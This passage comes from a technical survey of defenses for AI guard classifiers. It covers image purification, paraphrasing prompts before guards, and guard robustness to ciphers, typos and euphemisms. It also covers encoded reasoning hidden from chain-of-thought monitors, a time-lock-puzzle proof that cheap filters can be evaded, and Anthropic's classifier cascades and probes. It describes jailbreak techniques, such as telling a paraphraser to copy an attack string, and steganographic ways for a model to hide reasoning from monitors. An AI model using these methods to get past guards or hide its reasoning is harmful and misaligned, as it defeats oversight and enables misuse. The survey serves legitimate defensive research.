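A real attacker cannot know the random choices in advance, so these tests are harsher than a real attack. Attackers can partly make up for this by averaging over many draws. Liu and Wei found a correlation of only 0.17 between the change that such an attack produces and the best change for the draw that the purifier then uses. The 42% that Du and colleagues found is therefore a better estimate of the accuracy that remains on CIFAR-10 against a well-informed attacker who can change no color value by more than 8 steps. Standard diffusion purifiers offer almost no protection against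 smooth changes without that cap.

### Compression and invented detail

A way to clean a picture with less computation is to compress it and rebuild it, because compression discards detail that people hardly notice. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel et al., 2025) tested several compressors that process images before ImageNet classifiers see them. Some are designed to stay close to the original, while others are designed for realism and fill in plausible detail, such as new leaf texture on a tree.

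One compressor, CRDR, has an adjustable realism setting. Under a 400-step attack with changes of up to 4/255, the classifier was right on 19.2% of pictures at high realism and 7.7% at low realism. Part of this gap arises because realistic pictures are easier to classify even without an attack, when accuracy was 62% at high realism and 46% at low realism. But the classifier also kept a larger share of its correct answers under attack at high realism, 31% compared with 17% at low realism. With JPEG compression, accuracy under attack was 0.3%.

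With another compressor, Hyperprior, accuracy under the same attack stayed at about 79%, far higher than with CRDR. But the attack worked just as well when random numbers replaced Hyperprior's gradients, so the gradients had given the attacker no useful information. When the attacker computed gradients through a small network that imitates Hyperprior, accuracy fell to 1%.

Räber and colleagues conclude that realistic compression favors the defender, because the attacker's changes have to survive compression and still mislead the classifier. But the remaining protection is modest. CRDR's accuracy at high realism was 36% after ten attack steps and just over half that after 400. With larger changes of 8/255, it was 6.5% after 400 steps. Adding CRDR also made all 11 of the attack-trained classifiers they tried less accurate. Its main advantage over diffusion is speed. It cleans 100 pictures in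 1.5 seconds, while Lee and Kim's improved diffusion purifier takes more than an hour.

Invented texture does no harm if the classifier only has to recognize a tree, but it could seriously mislead a model that has to read a price or a dosage, because an invented digit may look as realistic as the original.

### Cleaning what a web agent reads

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested purifiers on two tasks that require different amounts of detail. Their agent used Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes text and pictures together. In one task, it answered questions about text in photographs, such as the words on a sign. In the other, it looked at a web-shop page with five product photos and picked the product the user had asked for.

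They tested three recent diffusion purifiers. Divide-and-Conquer (DC) adds more noise to the parts of the picture that the model attends to most. SSNI estimates a suitable noise level for each input, and DiffCAP uses the picture's internal representation to decide when to stop adding noise. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the agent lost on unattacked pictures.

| Cleaning method | Reading text in photos | Choosing a product |
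|---|---|---|
| DC, picture resized to 256 × 256 pixels | 35.7 | 16.5 |
| DC, original size, 200 denoising steps | 11.4 | 3.0 |
| DC, original size, 4 denoising steps | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| SSNI, original size | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| DiffCAP, original size | −0.8 | 1.0 |

Choosing among five photos is close to a classifier's task, while reading a sign is closer to what a generator needs from an image. Cleaning a resized picture reduced accuracy about twice as much on sign reading as on photo choice. With a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy fell by 58.8 points on sign reading and 22.5 points on photo choice. These results support the idea that a classifier can do without detail that a generator needs.

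The results at the original image size are weaker evidence that the guard has a special advantage. At that size, the four-step version of DC lowered scores by almost the same amount on both tasks, so most of the reader's loss came from shrinking the picture. If cleaning lowers the score by only three or four points, the developer could clean the picture for both models, which would leave the guard little special advantage.

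However, the small loss in text-reading performance depends on voting. Lin and colleagues purified each photo 20 times and used the agent's most common answer. With only one purified copy, the average loss was 10.8 points. Voting works for a few words from a sign but not for long answers, so a generator describing a whole document would probably lose about as much as with a single copy. Voting is also slow, because each copy takes about 1.4 seconds to purify.

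### Attacks on the cleaned shop pages

In the shop, the attacker wanted the agent to pick a particular wrong product and could change each color value in that product's photo by up to 64 steps. People notice changes this large but can still recognize the product. Lin and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the agent's model but not the defense, and an adaptive attacker who also computed gradients through the defense. The table shows how often the agent still chose correctly.

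| Cleaning method | Accuracy lost without an attack | Accuracy, defense unknown | Accuracy, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 16/255 | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion at a fixed noise level of 0.2 | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| DC, 4 denoising steps | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC, 4 denoising steps, more noise outside the attended area | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

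SSNI fell from 45% to 30% and DiffCAP from 25% to 10%, on a smaller set of 20 pages.

JPEG compression and plain noise therefore worked mainly against attackers who did not expect them. The diffusion purifiers kept much more of their protection, but their true robustness may be lower than the table's figures because the adaptive attack ran for only 60 steps. When Lin and colleagues extended it to 180 steps and added a restart on 20 pages, accuracy with the fixed noise level fell from 95% to 80%, while the accuracy of standard four-step DC hardly changed. They ran no adaptive attack on the photos with text, so it is unknown how well purification protects an agent that has to read.

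Heavier noise again helped only up to a point. Against attackers who didn't know about the defense, the agent had 52% accuracy at a fixed noise level of 0.1, 88% at 0.3 and 82% at 0.4. Its accuracy loss on unattacked pages rose from 1.0 to 7.0 and then to 15.5 points.

A purifier cannot avoid this loss of accuracy by leaving the important parts of the page uncleaned, because the attacker targets the same parts. Cleaning only the product photos with the strongest version of DC lowered accuracy about as much as cleaning the whole page, while cleaning everything except the photos lowered it by less than one point. In the reading task, an attack confined to the letters succeeded on half of the images, compared with about 5% for an attack on an equally large area without text.

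### Giving only the guard a cleaned copy

In all of these experiments, the model that labels the picture or acts on it receives the cleaned copy. A guard needs less detail than the vision-language model it protects, so a system could clean only the guard's copy and give the vision-language model the original. None of these experiments directly tests that arrangement.

The benefit of cleaning only the guard's copy of an image should depend on the attacker's goal. If a user slightly alters a forbidden picture so that the guard will allow it, cleaning the guard's copy may remove the alteration and leave the forbidden content visible. The developer could also choose a noise level that suits the guard alone.

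Suppose a seller alters a product photo to make a shopping agent buy the wrong item. If the guard sees a successfully cleaned page while the agent reads the original, the guard will find nothing to block and the agent will buy the wrong item. The guard could catch this attack by comparing the agent's choices on the two pages and blocking the purchase if they differ. But cleaning also changes some choices on harmless pages. The four-step version of DC lowered the agent's accuracy on unattacked pages by three points, so this check would wrongly block purchases on at least about 3% of them.

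## Paraphrasing text before a monitor reads it

In the paraphrase defense, a language model called the paraphraser rewords a prompt before the generator or the guard classifier reads it. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, compare this to purifying an image, since the paraphraser should preserve the request but not the attacker's additions. One of their test prompts was a request for a plan to hack into a network and steal information, followed by a nonsense string from the GCG search. The generator complied with this prompt. The paraphraser dropped the nonsense and produced a fluent request for a way to breach the network, which the generator refused.

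### Two places for the paraphraser

If the generator answers the reworded prompt, most attack strings never reach it. But every user's prompt is reworded, which can remove what the user is asking about. For example, the paraphraser may correct a sentence before the generator receives the request to fix its grammar, or remove the bug from a program that a user has a question about. Paraphrasing also delays the answer.

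If only the guard reads the paraphrase, the generator answers the original prompt, so harmless users lose nothing unless paraphrasing causes the guard to make more mistakes. However, once the guard allows a request, any attack string reaches the generator intact, along with anything the paraphraser left out and the guard therefore never saw. If both models read the paraphrase, the omitted content is missing for both.

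### The first tests

Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt, then had the generator answer the reworded version. They used no separate guard, so the outcome depended on whether the generator itself refused. The attack strings were 20 tokens long and came from a search on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, two early open models. The table shows how often the generator complied with harmful requests.

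| Generator | With attack string | With attack string, prompt reworded | Without attack string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

After rewording, Vicuna and Guanaco complied with attack prompts about as often as they comply with plain harmful requests. Rewording did little for Alpaca, which refuses almost nothing, so the defense depends on how well the model that reads the reworded prompt can recognize harm. Alpaca's compliance rate fell slightly below its rate without an attack because ChatGPT sometimes refused to reword a harmful prompt.

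Paraphrasing lowered answer quality on ordinary instructions by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Part of this loss may come from ChatGPT occasionally answering an instruction instead of rewording it, after which Vicuna thanked the user for the information. A better paraphraser should do this less often. Jain and colleagues suggest rewording only the prompts that a detector finds suspicious, so that a false alarm lowers the quality of the answer but doesn't block it.

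The same results give a rough estimate of how well a paraphraser would work if it reworded prompts only for a guard. Suppose the guard is a second copy of Vicuna, and the system blocks any request whose reworded prompt the guard refuses. The guard would have let through 5% of these attacks, and Vicuna would still have answered harmless users' original prompts. Against attackers who do not expect a paraphraser, this setup would have protected Vicuna as well as rewording the prompts it answers, while avoiding most of the loss in quality.

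An attacker who expects the paraphraser can try to make it reproduce the attack string. Jain and colleagues showed that this is possible with access to the paraphraser's weights. They found a nonsense prompt that made Llama 2 7B, acting as the paraphraser, output all ten tokens of a given attack string. They expected the attack to be much harder without the weights. More generally, they thought simple defenses might work better for text than for images, because searching over words is slow and takes a lot of computation.

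### The Purple Problem

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, got past the paraphraser without searching for anything new. To avoid disputes over what counts as harmful, they defined an output as unsafe if it contained the word "purple". They trained three models to avoid the word, even when a user asked which color red and blue make. The models never used it on ordinary questions, but with a GCG string attached to the question, they avoided it at most 3.5% of the time.

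Having ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before it reached the models seemed to solve the problem. Kim and colleagues then added a sentence to each prompt instructing the paraphraser to end by repeating the attack string exactly, and it often did. The table gives the defense success rate, which is the share of attacked questions whose answers did not contain the word.

| Model behind the paraphraser | Ordinary attack strings | Attack that instructs the paraphraser |
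|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 100% | 10.2% |
| Vicuna | 100% | 37.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 99.6% | 17.9% |

The attack works because the paraphraser is a language model that follows instructions, and the attacker writes part of its input. Telling the paraphraser to ignore instructions inside the prompt may not prevent this, since Spotlighting, which marks text for a similar purpose, failed against the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues. The rates in the table may also overstate how well the defense works, because Kim and colleagues used one unoptimized, handwritten sentence.

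When only the guard reads the paraphrase, the attacker's task may become easier. The attack string no longer has to pass through the paraphraser intact, because the generator reads the original. The attacker only needs the paraphraser to return something harmless. For example, the text could ask the paraphraser to reword only its last paragraph, which is about baking bread. Kim and colleagues did not test this attack, so its success rate is unknown.

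Kim and colleagues recommend checking outputs instead of altering inputs. In the Purple Problem, a filter that rejects every answer containing "purple" cannot fail, because the problem defines a harmful answer as one that contains that word. Real harms have no such exact check. When Kim and colleagues filtered the output of Llama 2 Chat with a classifier from the safety benchmark HarmBench, the classifier rejected 64.3% of the model's answers to harmless reading-comprehension questions.

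### What rewording keeps and what it loses

A GCG string works only as an exact sequence of tokens and has no meaning for a paraphrase to preserve. But a faithful paraphrase has to keep a persuasive framing, such as a user's claim to be a nurse or a request set in a novel, because the framing is part of the prompt's meaning. SmoothLLM's random character changes were likewise much less effective against readable prompts.

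Rewording can even help an attacker if the guard recognizes known attacks by their wording. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, found guards of this kind when they tested 15 models for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. One of the attacks, DeepInception, hides a request in a story with several nested scenes. Granite Guardian 3 2B, a small guard from IBM, caught all 100 harmful requests in the published template. It also flagged all 100 harmless requests in the same template, so it was probably reacting to the template itself. When Bassani and Sanchez rewrote the template but kept its logic, the guard missed 98% of the harmful requests if the attacker could choose the best scene for each. A paraphraser might help an attacker in the same way, by removing the phrases that a guard has learned to recognize.

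Paraphrasers also lose content by accident. Jain and colleagues limited each rewording to 100 tokens, which would cut off the end of a long prompt. If the guard read the shortened version while the model received the original, an attacker could hide a forbidden request from the guard by putting it after a long harmless passage.

Codes can also hide harmful requests from a guard. Bassani and Sanchez wrote such requests in Morse code, in a simple letter-substitution cipher and as character numbers. For 12 of the 15 models, at least one of these codes hid every request. Many general-purpose language models can read such codes. If the paraphraser can too, it may give the guard a plain-language version that the guard can judge. If it cannot, it may drop the passage as noise, and a stronger generator may still decode the passage.

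A guard could check both the original prompt and its paraphrase, and block the request if either looks harmful. The attacker would then need a prompt that passes in both forms. As with erase-and-check, checking the extra version would add some false alarms.

### Typos, disguised words and euphemisms

A guard that reads reworded text should give the same verdict however someone phrases a request. Bassani and Sanchez tested how far guards fall short of this. They altered the keywords of their 100 harmful prompts with typos or disguises, such as missing vowels or numbers in place of letters, and wrote a veiled version of each prompt with euphemisms and hints. They also used the GCG search to attack the guards directly. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that three of the guards missed. For typos, disguises and codes, the attacker could pick the variant that worked best on each prompt.

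| Change to the prompt | Llama Guard 3 8B | Granite Guardian 3 2B | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 28% |
| Typos | 20% | 0% | 48% |
| Disguised keywords | 32% | 0% | 64% |
| Veiled wording | 32% | 3% | 49% |
| Codes | 100% | 43% | 100% |
| One GCG token | 54% | 41% | 61% |

Granite Guardian's apparent robustness to typos comes partly from flagging unusual text, whether or not it is harmful. When the researchers replaced one letter in each keyword of 100 harmless prompts, it flagged 62% of them, up from 3%. A paraphraser that first turned the text into ordinary English might reduce both the missed attacks and these false alarms. It would probably also remove a single GCG token. Bassani and Sanchez suggest something similar for typos but did not test it.

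Veiled wording is harder to undo, because a paraphraser that keeps a euphemism's meaning may replace it with another euphemism. To help the guard, the paraphraser would have to state what the user is hinting at, and it could then read harm into an innocent prompt. Bassani and Sanchez wrote the veiled prompts by hand because automatic methods often changed the meaning, which is a risk for paraphrasers in general. Their test used only plainly harmful English prompts and mostly guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about the specialized guards around the newest models.

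### Guards that change their verdict on the same meaning

Ordinary rewording can change a guard's verdict even when no attacker is involved. Guards read answers as well as prompts, and in *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six open guards that score the safety of an answer from 0 to 1. A language model reworded each answer several times and discarded versions that it judged to have a different meaning. In one example, a guard scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 and another polite refusal at 0.41, which counts as unsafe because it is below the threshold of 0.5.

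Rewording changed verdicts mostly from unsafe to safe. Among answers a guard confidently scored as unsafe, between 36% and 75%, depending on the guard, had at least one rewording that it scored as safe. Among confidently safe answers, fewer than 1% had a rewording that it scored as unsafe. A guard that reads a single rewording will therefore sometimes let through an answer it would have blocked in the original wording. A guard that reads several rewordings and blocks the answer if any looks unsafe could avoid many of these errors, with few extra false alarms on clearly safe answers. It would also block more borderline answers, whose verdicts changed often.

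However, some of the changed verdicts may have been correct. The model that checked the meanings was small, and on a standard test of similar sentences, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. A strict confidence limit raised this to 92%. One accepted rewording changed "Don't let anyone in" to "Prevent any unauthorized access", and the guard's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. These sentences differ in meaning, and there was some reason to score the second higher.

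Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to score all rewordings of an answer alike. The method needs no human labels:

1. Score every rewording in the set.
2. Choose one target score for the whole set.
3. Train the guard to reduce the average distance between its scores and the target.

The choice of training target matters a great deal. Suppose a guard gives five rewordings of a harmful answer safety scores of 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.60 and 0.90. Their mean is 0.43, so training toward the mean would teach the guard to score the answer as nearly safe. Pinneri and Louizos instead choose the target based on how the scores are spread. If a few are much higher than the rest, as in this example, they use a low target such as the 25th percentile, which is 0.22. If a few are much lower, they use a high target, and if the spread is even, they use one slightly below the middle. In their tests, training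 toward the mean lowered the guards' accuracy, and it made them more consistent partly because they labeled nearly everything safe.

Training toward the adjusted target reduced the variation between rewordings by about 58% and raised accuracy on a separate safety test by about 2.5% on average. Results on unfamiliar styles, such as legal language and pirate talk, were mixed. All six guards changed fewer of their confidently unsafe verdicts, but three changed more of their confidently safe ones. The study did not include deliberate attacks.

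A guard trained this way gets some of the benefit of a paraphraser and still reads the full text, so it is a good baseline for testing paraphrasers.

### When the generator hides information

In all of these cases, a user or an outsider writes the misleading text. The generator itself may also write text that hides something from the monitor. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of harmful plans. A model could hide some of its reasoning in its choice of words and read it back later, which researchers call encoded reasoning.

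Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, trained GPT-3.5 to hide its reasoning in harmless text in a simple case. The model had to guess a user's politics from a birth year and a remark about the president elected when the user was a certain age, then give the opinion the user would like. Without reasoning first, it succeeded 54% of the time. The researchers then taught it 18 harmless opening sentences, each standing for a different election year. By choosing the right opening, the model could note the year without appearing to, and its success rate rose to 80%. Openings chosen at random gave no benefit.

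To find out how much hidden information survives rewording, Roger and Greenblatt built stronger codes than models seemed likely to invent at the time. They had GPT-4 hide messages in made-up acronyms, for example, or in a statement of its own age. GPT-3.5 reworded the answers, and a decoder tried to recover the messages. If a message has n bits and the decoder recovers it perfectly in a share f of cases, they estimate the hidden information per answer as

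C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

The formula treats every other case as a total loss. A 30-bit message that gets through 5% of the time carries about 1.2 bits on average.

Rewording almost always left less than 2 bits of hidden information per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Three bits are enough to pick one of eight prearranged messages. The paraphraser worked best when it was also given the question and kept only what was relevant to it. A judge model rated reworded answers to general instructions about 8% worse than the originals. On math problems the loss was small, and the reworded answers kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, but the judge rated how good the reasoning looked, not whether the final answer was right.

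At three bits per kilobyte, a short answer can carry few bits, but 100 kilobytes of reasoning could carry about 300. Roger and Greenblatt also assume that the developer trains the paraphraser last, so they leave out tricks aimed at a particular paraphraser, like the one that worked in the Purple Problem.

The paraphraser was a weaker model, so that it could not read the hidden code and carry it over. However, some choices are too hard for a weak model to redo. A large prime number in a cryptographic program might contain a message, but the paraphraser may be unable to find another suitable prime. It also may not know whether it can safely swap two steps in a program. On such tasks, the paraphraser either leaves more room for hidden information or damages the work.

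### Rewording the text a model continues from

To stop encoded reasoning, the paraphraser has to reword each paragraph the generator writes, and the generator has to continue from the new version. A code hidden in the old wording is then gone before the generator can use it. If the paraphraser rewords only the monitor's copy, the generator can still use the code in its original text, and the monitor loses the odd phrases that might have revealed it. Rewording only that copy could still remove strings that a generator writes to confuse the monitor.

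Frequent rewording of this kind is difficult in practice because it interrupts the generator and gives it text in an unfamiliar style. In one exploratory test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on math problems fell by 7% when it had to split its reasoning into marked blocks, even without any rewording.

Paraphrasing less frequently avoids this problem but leaves a gap. As *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) explains, a model could do long hidden reasoning and then state the result in plain words. A paraphraser that runs afterwards destroys the hidden steps but keeps the result.

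Developers can also use rewording to test whether a model depends on encoded reasoning. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* reports such a test on an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reworded 10,000 of that model's correct solutions to math problems. The researchers then trained one copy of the base model on the original solutions and another on the reworded ones, and the two reached almost the same accuracy. If the wording had carried much hidden reasoning, the second copy should have done clearly worse. A rough estimate in the discussion of the results is that encoded reasoning could account for at most about 7 percentage points of accuracy, assuming that rewording broke at least a fifth of any hidden links. Leaving out the reasoning altogether lowered accuracy by more than 50 points.

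One objection is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet may use the same code as its successor and have preserved it. Another is that a model has little reason to hide its reasoning about math. The test also cannot find a code that survives rewording, as Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) note in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. They propose measuring how much more a text helps a model that may know the code than it helps a similar model that does not.

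A developer could use a paraphraser throughout training, so that the generator never benefits from a code that the paraphraser destroys. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) adds that this would also discourage the generator from drifting into a private shorthand, because the paraphraser would garble it and the generator's performance would suffer. But the training could also teach the generator a code that survives paraphrasing. Researchers have already trained two language models to communicate secretly past a paraphraser. The roadmap suggests training with one paraphraser and deploying with a very different one, in the hope that a code learned with the first will not survive the second.

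Choosing a paraphraser is still difficult. A weak model may miss important content, but a strong one, such as another copy of the generator, might recognize a code hidden in the text and deliberately preserve it.

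## When the guard sees or computes less than the generator

A guard that is weaker than the generator can miss a message that the generator can interpret, such as a request written in cipher. A developer can train the guard to recognize known ciphers. But *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some generators, no amount of training is enough if the guard reads only the prompt and does far less computation than the generator.

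### Time-lock puzzles

The proof hides a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which anyone can solve, but only after a set amount of computation. In the version that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996, the creator multiplies two large secret primes p and q to get a number n, and picks a random number r. The puzzle consists of n and r. Its solution is

r^(2^t) mod n,

which is the remainder after squaring r a total of t times and dividing by n.

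Someone who doesn't know the primes has to do the t squarings one after another. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so extra processors hardly help. The creator has a shortcut, because the remainders of r, r², r³ and so on start to repeat after at most (p − 1)(q − 1) steps. The creator can therefore compute

e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1)

and then r^e mod n, which is the same number as the solution. If n has about 600 digits and t is a billion, the creator needs a few thousand multiplications and everyone else needs a billion. Nobody has proved that there is no faster way, so the theorem has to assume it.

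### The theorem on prompt filters

To rule out guards that block everything, Ball and colleagues require the guard to accept nearly all prompts from an innocent prompt generator G, a language model that imitates ordinary users. G also has to produce many different prompts, because otherwise a message could not be hidden in them.

Take any such G and any model M that needs about t steps per token. If time-lock puzzles are secure, there is a modified model M′ and an attacker's program G′ with these properties:

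- M′ answers almost all of G's prompts exactly as M does.
- For each harmful request in a given set, G′ quickly writes a prompt that makes M′ respond as M would to the request itself.
- No guard that runs in much less than t^ε steps can tell the prompts of G′ from those of G much better than by guessing. Here ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

Since the guard accepts G's prompts, it also has to accept most of the attacker's.

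The proof works as follows:

1. The attacker creates a time-lock puzzle and encrypts the harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. After some processing, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like a string R of random bits.
2. A language model normally picks each word at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. The attacker runs G but uses R in place of the random numbers. The result is an ordinary-looking prompt, perhaps a request for a poem.
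3. M′ works out from the prompt which random bits produced it. It then solves the puzzle, decrypts the harmful request and answers it. If the bits contain no hidden request, M′ answers the prompt as written.

For example, if G has four equally likely ways to begin a prompt, the choice of opening can encode two bits of R. When the probabilities are uneven, a word doesn't determine exactly which bits led to it, so the method uses the leftover randomness in choosing the next word.

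A guard that could recognize the attacker's prompts could also tell R from random bits without solving the puzzle, which contradicts the assumption. This holds even if the guard knows G and the whole method, because the attacker and M′ share no secret. Blurring or rewording the guard's copy of the prompt doesn't help either, because a fast transformation followed by a fast guard is itself a fast guard, so the theorem covers it.

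Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about filters that edit the prompt before the generator reads it. The theorem relies on watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in text. If a watermark survives a given class of edits, an attacker can use it to get a harmful request past any fast filter that makes only those edits. No known watermark survives every edit, so the theorem may not apply to a filter that thoroughly paraphrases the prompt.

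### Limits of the theorem

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that M′ is contrived. No developer would deliberately build a model that searches every prompt for a hidden puzzle, and the theorem shows only that such a model could exist. But Ball and colleagues argue that an outside body, such as a regulator, may have to filter a model it cannot inspect, so its filter should work for every possible model. Existing models also decode and follow hidden instructions in simpler ways.

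The theorem also requires a very large gap in computation. If ε is one half and the generator takes a trillion steps, for example, the theorem covers only guards that take far fewer than a million. It does not cover a guard that does a tenth or a hundredth of the generator's computation, and many real guards are in that range. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, guards trained on examples that a language model writes from a list of rules, added 23.7% to the computation required. The revised version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), concludes that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability, which is a much stronger claim than the theorem supports.

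M′ answers the hidden request in plain language, so a guard that reads the answer could still block it. Ball and colleagues also have a theorem about output filters, including filters that do more computation than the generator, but it applies only when the harm in an answer is extremely hard to recognize. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when the harm is easy to recognize.

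Their experiments use simple ciphers in place of time-lock puzzles. Llama Guard 2 missed 34% of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts in their original form and 88% when each letter was shifted three places in the alphabet. ShieldGemma 2B missed 79% of the original prompts and 92% of the shifted ones. Both guards are small, and most of the tests measured only whether a coded prompt got past the guard, not whether a strong generator then gave a harmful answer.

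Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that other researchers used a cipher to get past the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Ball and colleagues say the same attack defeated safety mechanisms inside those models, so it is weaker evidence about separate guards.

### Reading the prompt together with the answer

A guard can also miss an attack because it reads only part of the conversation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found this weakness in Anthropic's earlier system, which used one guard to read prompts and another to read answers without the prompts (*Constitutional Classifiers++*). Reconstruction attacks split a forbidden request into pieces, scatter them through harmless material, and have the generator reassemble them. Output obfuscation attacks have the generator answer in code words or metaphors. Both kinds of attack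 usually make the generator's answers worse.

The researchers replaced the two guards with an exchange classifier, a guard that judges the answer together with the prompt that produced it. It first checks the prompt, then keeps checking the answer as the generator writes it. An answer about "food flavorings", for example, looks harmless without the prompt, which uses the phrase to mean chemical reagents.

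Let Y be the true class of the exchange, X the prompt and A the answer. The evidence available to the two kinds of guard differs by

I(Y; X, A) − I(Y; A) = I(Y; X | A) ≥ 0.

The right-hand side is the evidence that the prompt adds once the guard has read the answer. If the code words are well chosen, the answer alone may carry almost no evidence, in which case no improvement to an output-only guard can make up for the missing prompt.

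To compare the systems, Anthropic paid outside testers to attack them. The testers received eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and looked for a single method that would get answers to all of them. Language models graded each answer against a list of key points, and an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

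| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 27.8% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 3.5% |

The exchange classifier had fewer than half as many vulnerabilities per query as the separate guards. The researchers set both systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, so a stricter threshold does not explain the difference. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight questions, and it took 100 hours to find by the tester's own estimate. Four such attacks worked against the separate guards, and they took 27 hours to find on average.

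But the counts are small. If the two systems were equally robust and the 15 vulnerabilities fell at random among the 921,000 queries, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of them about 25% of the time.

The separate guards also protected an older generator, Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference, because earlier tests suggested that robustness depends mainly on the guard. Any bias could favor either system, because Opus 4 might refuse more attacks by itself or might be better at following attackers' complicated instructions.

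The exchange classifier also read answers with a larger model than the earlier output guard did, which is why it used 50% more computing power. So the experiment does not separate the benefit of reading the prompt from that of the extra computing power.

### A cheap guard in front of an expensive one

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues arranged two exchange classifiers in a cascade. A small guard checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a guard about three times its size, which decides whether to block them. The small guard can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm only triggers another check.

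If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each guard on one exchange and f is the share of exchanges that the small guard passes on, the average cost is

c₁ + f·c₂.

With c₁ at a third of c₂ and f at 10%, the cascade uses about 43% of the compute needed to run the large guard on everything, and the small guard accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute. The original exchange classifier used 5.4 times as much compute as the whole system, but newer models and faster software would have cut the large guard's compute to a third even without the cascade.

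A cascade gives attackers a weaker target. If an attack causes the small guard to classify an exchange as harmless, the exchange never reaches the large guard. Time-lock puzzles are an extreme case, because the large guard might have enough computing power to solve the puzzle but would never receive it.

The paid testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade, about the same rate as for the exchange classifier, and none worked on all eight questions. According to a footnote, however, expert attackers outside the paid program did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The rates in the table therefore show how hard the systems were for the paid testers to break, and the best attackers may find them much easier. The rates are also not exactly comparable, because Anthropic changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions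 before testing the cascade.

### Reusing the generator's computation

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the activations a generator computes while it processes text. Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe, the simplest kind. At each token it multiplies the activations ψ by learned weights w and adds a constant:

z = w·ψ + b.

A higher z means the exchange looks more harmful. During training, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens so one unusual word could not set off the probe.

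Training is complicated because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless sentences before one leads to a harmful request. Standard training would push the probe to give the shared beginning a 50% chance of harm. The researchers instead weighted each token's error in proportion to exp(z), where z is the probe's harm score for that token. Tokens with low scores therefore count very little, while confident false alarms on harmless exchanges count heavily.

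For a generator with 27 billion parameters, such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe needs so few because the generator has already done most of the computation required to interpret the text.

The impossibility theorem does not cover probes, because it assumes that the guard cannot see inside the generator. M′ has to decode the hidden request before answering it, and a probe might then detect the request in the activations. The probe could still miss it, because someone who built a model like M′ could try to disguise those activations too.

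On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, a probe that read all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of successful attacks, almost as few as a guard built on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku guard worked better than using either alone or combining two separate guards. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku guard's than another separate guard's scores did, so the probe and the Haiku guard could each correct some of the other's errors.

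These attempts came from attacks on other systems. Anthropic argues that a model's activations are much harder to manipulate than its output. But HiddenDetect, which also reads activations, failed against an adaptive attack that used the model's gradients, which attackers on commercial systems rarely have.

### The final system

Anthropic's final system puts a linear probe in front of a guard built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe reads every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the Haiku guard. The system then decides by a weighted score:

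z = 0.55·z(probe) + 0.45·z(guard).

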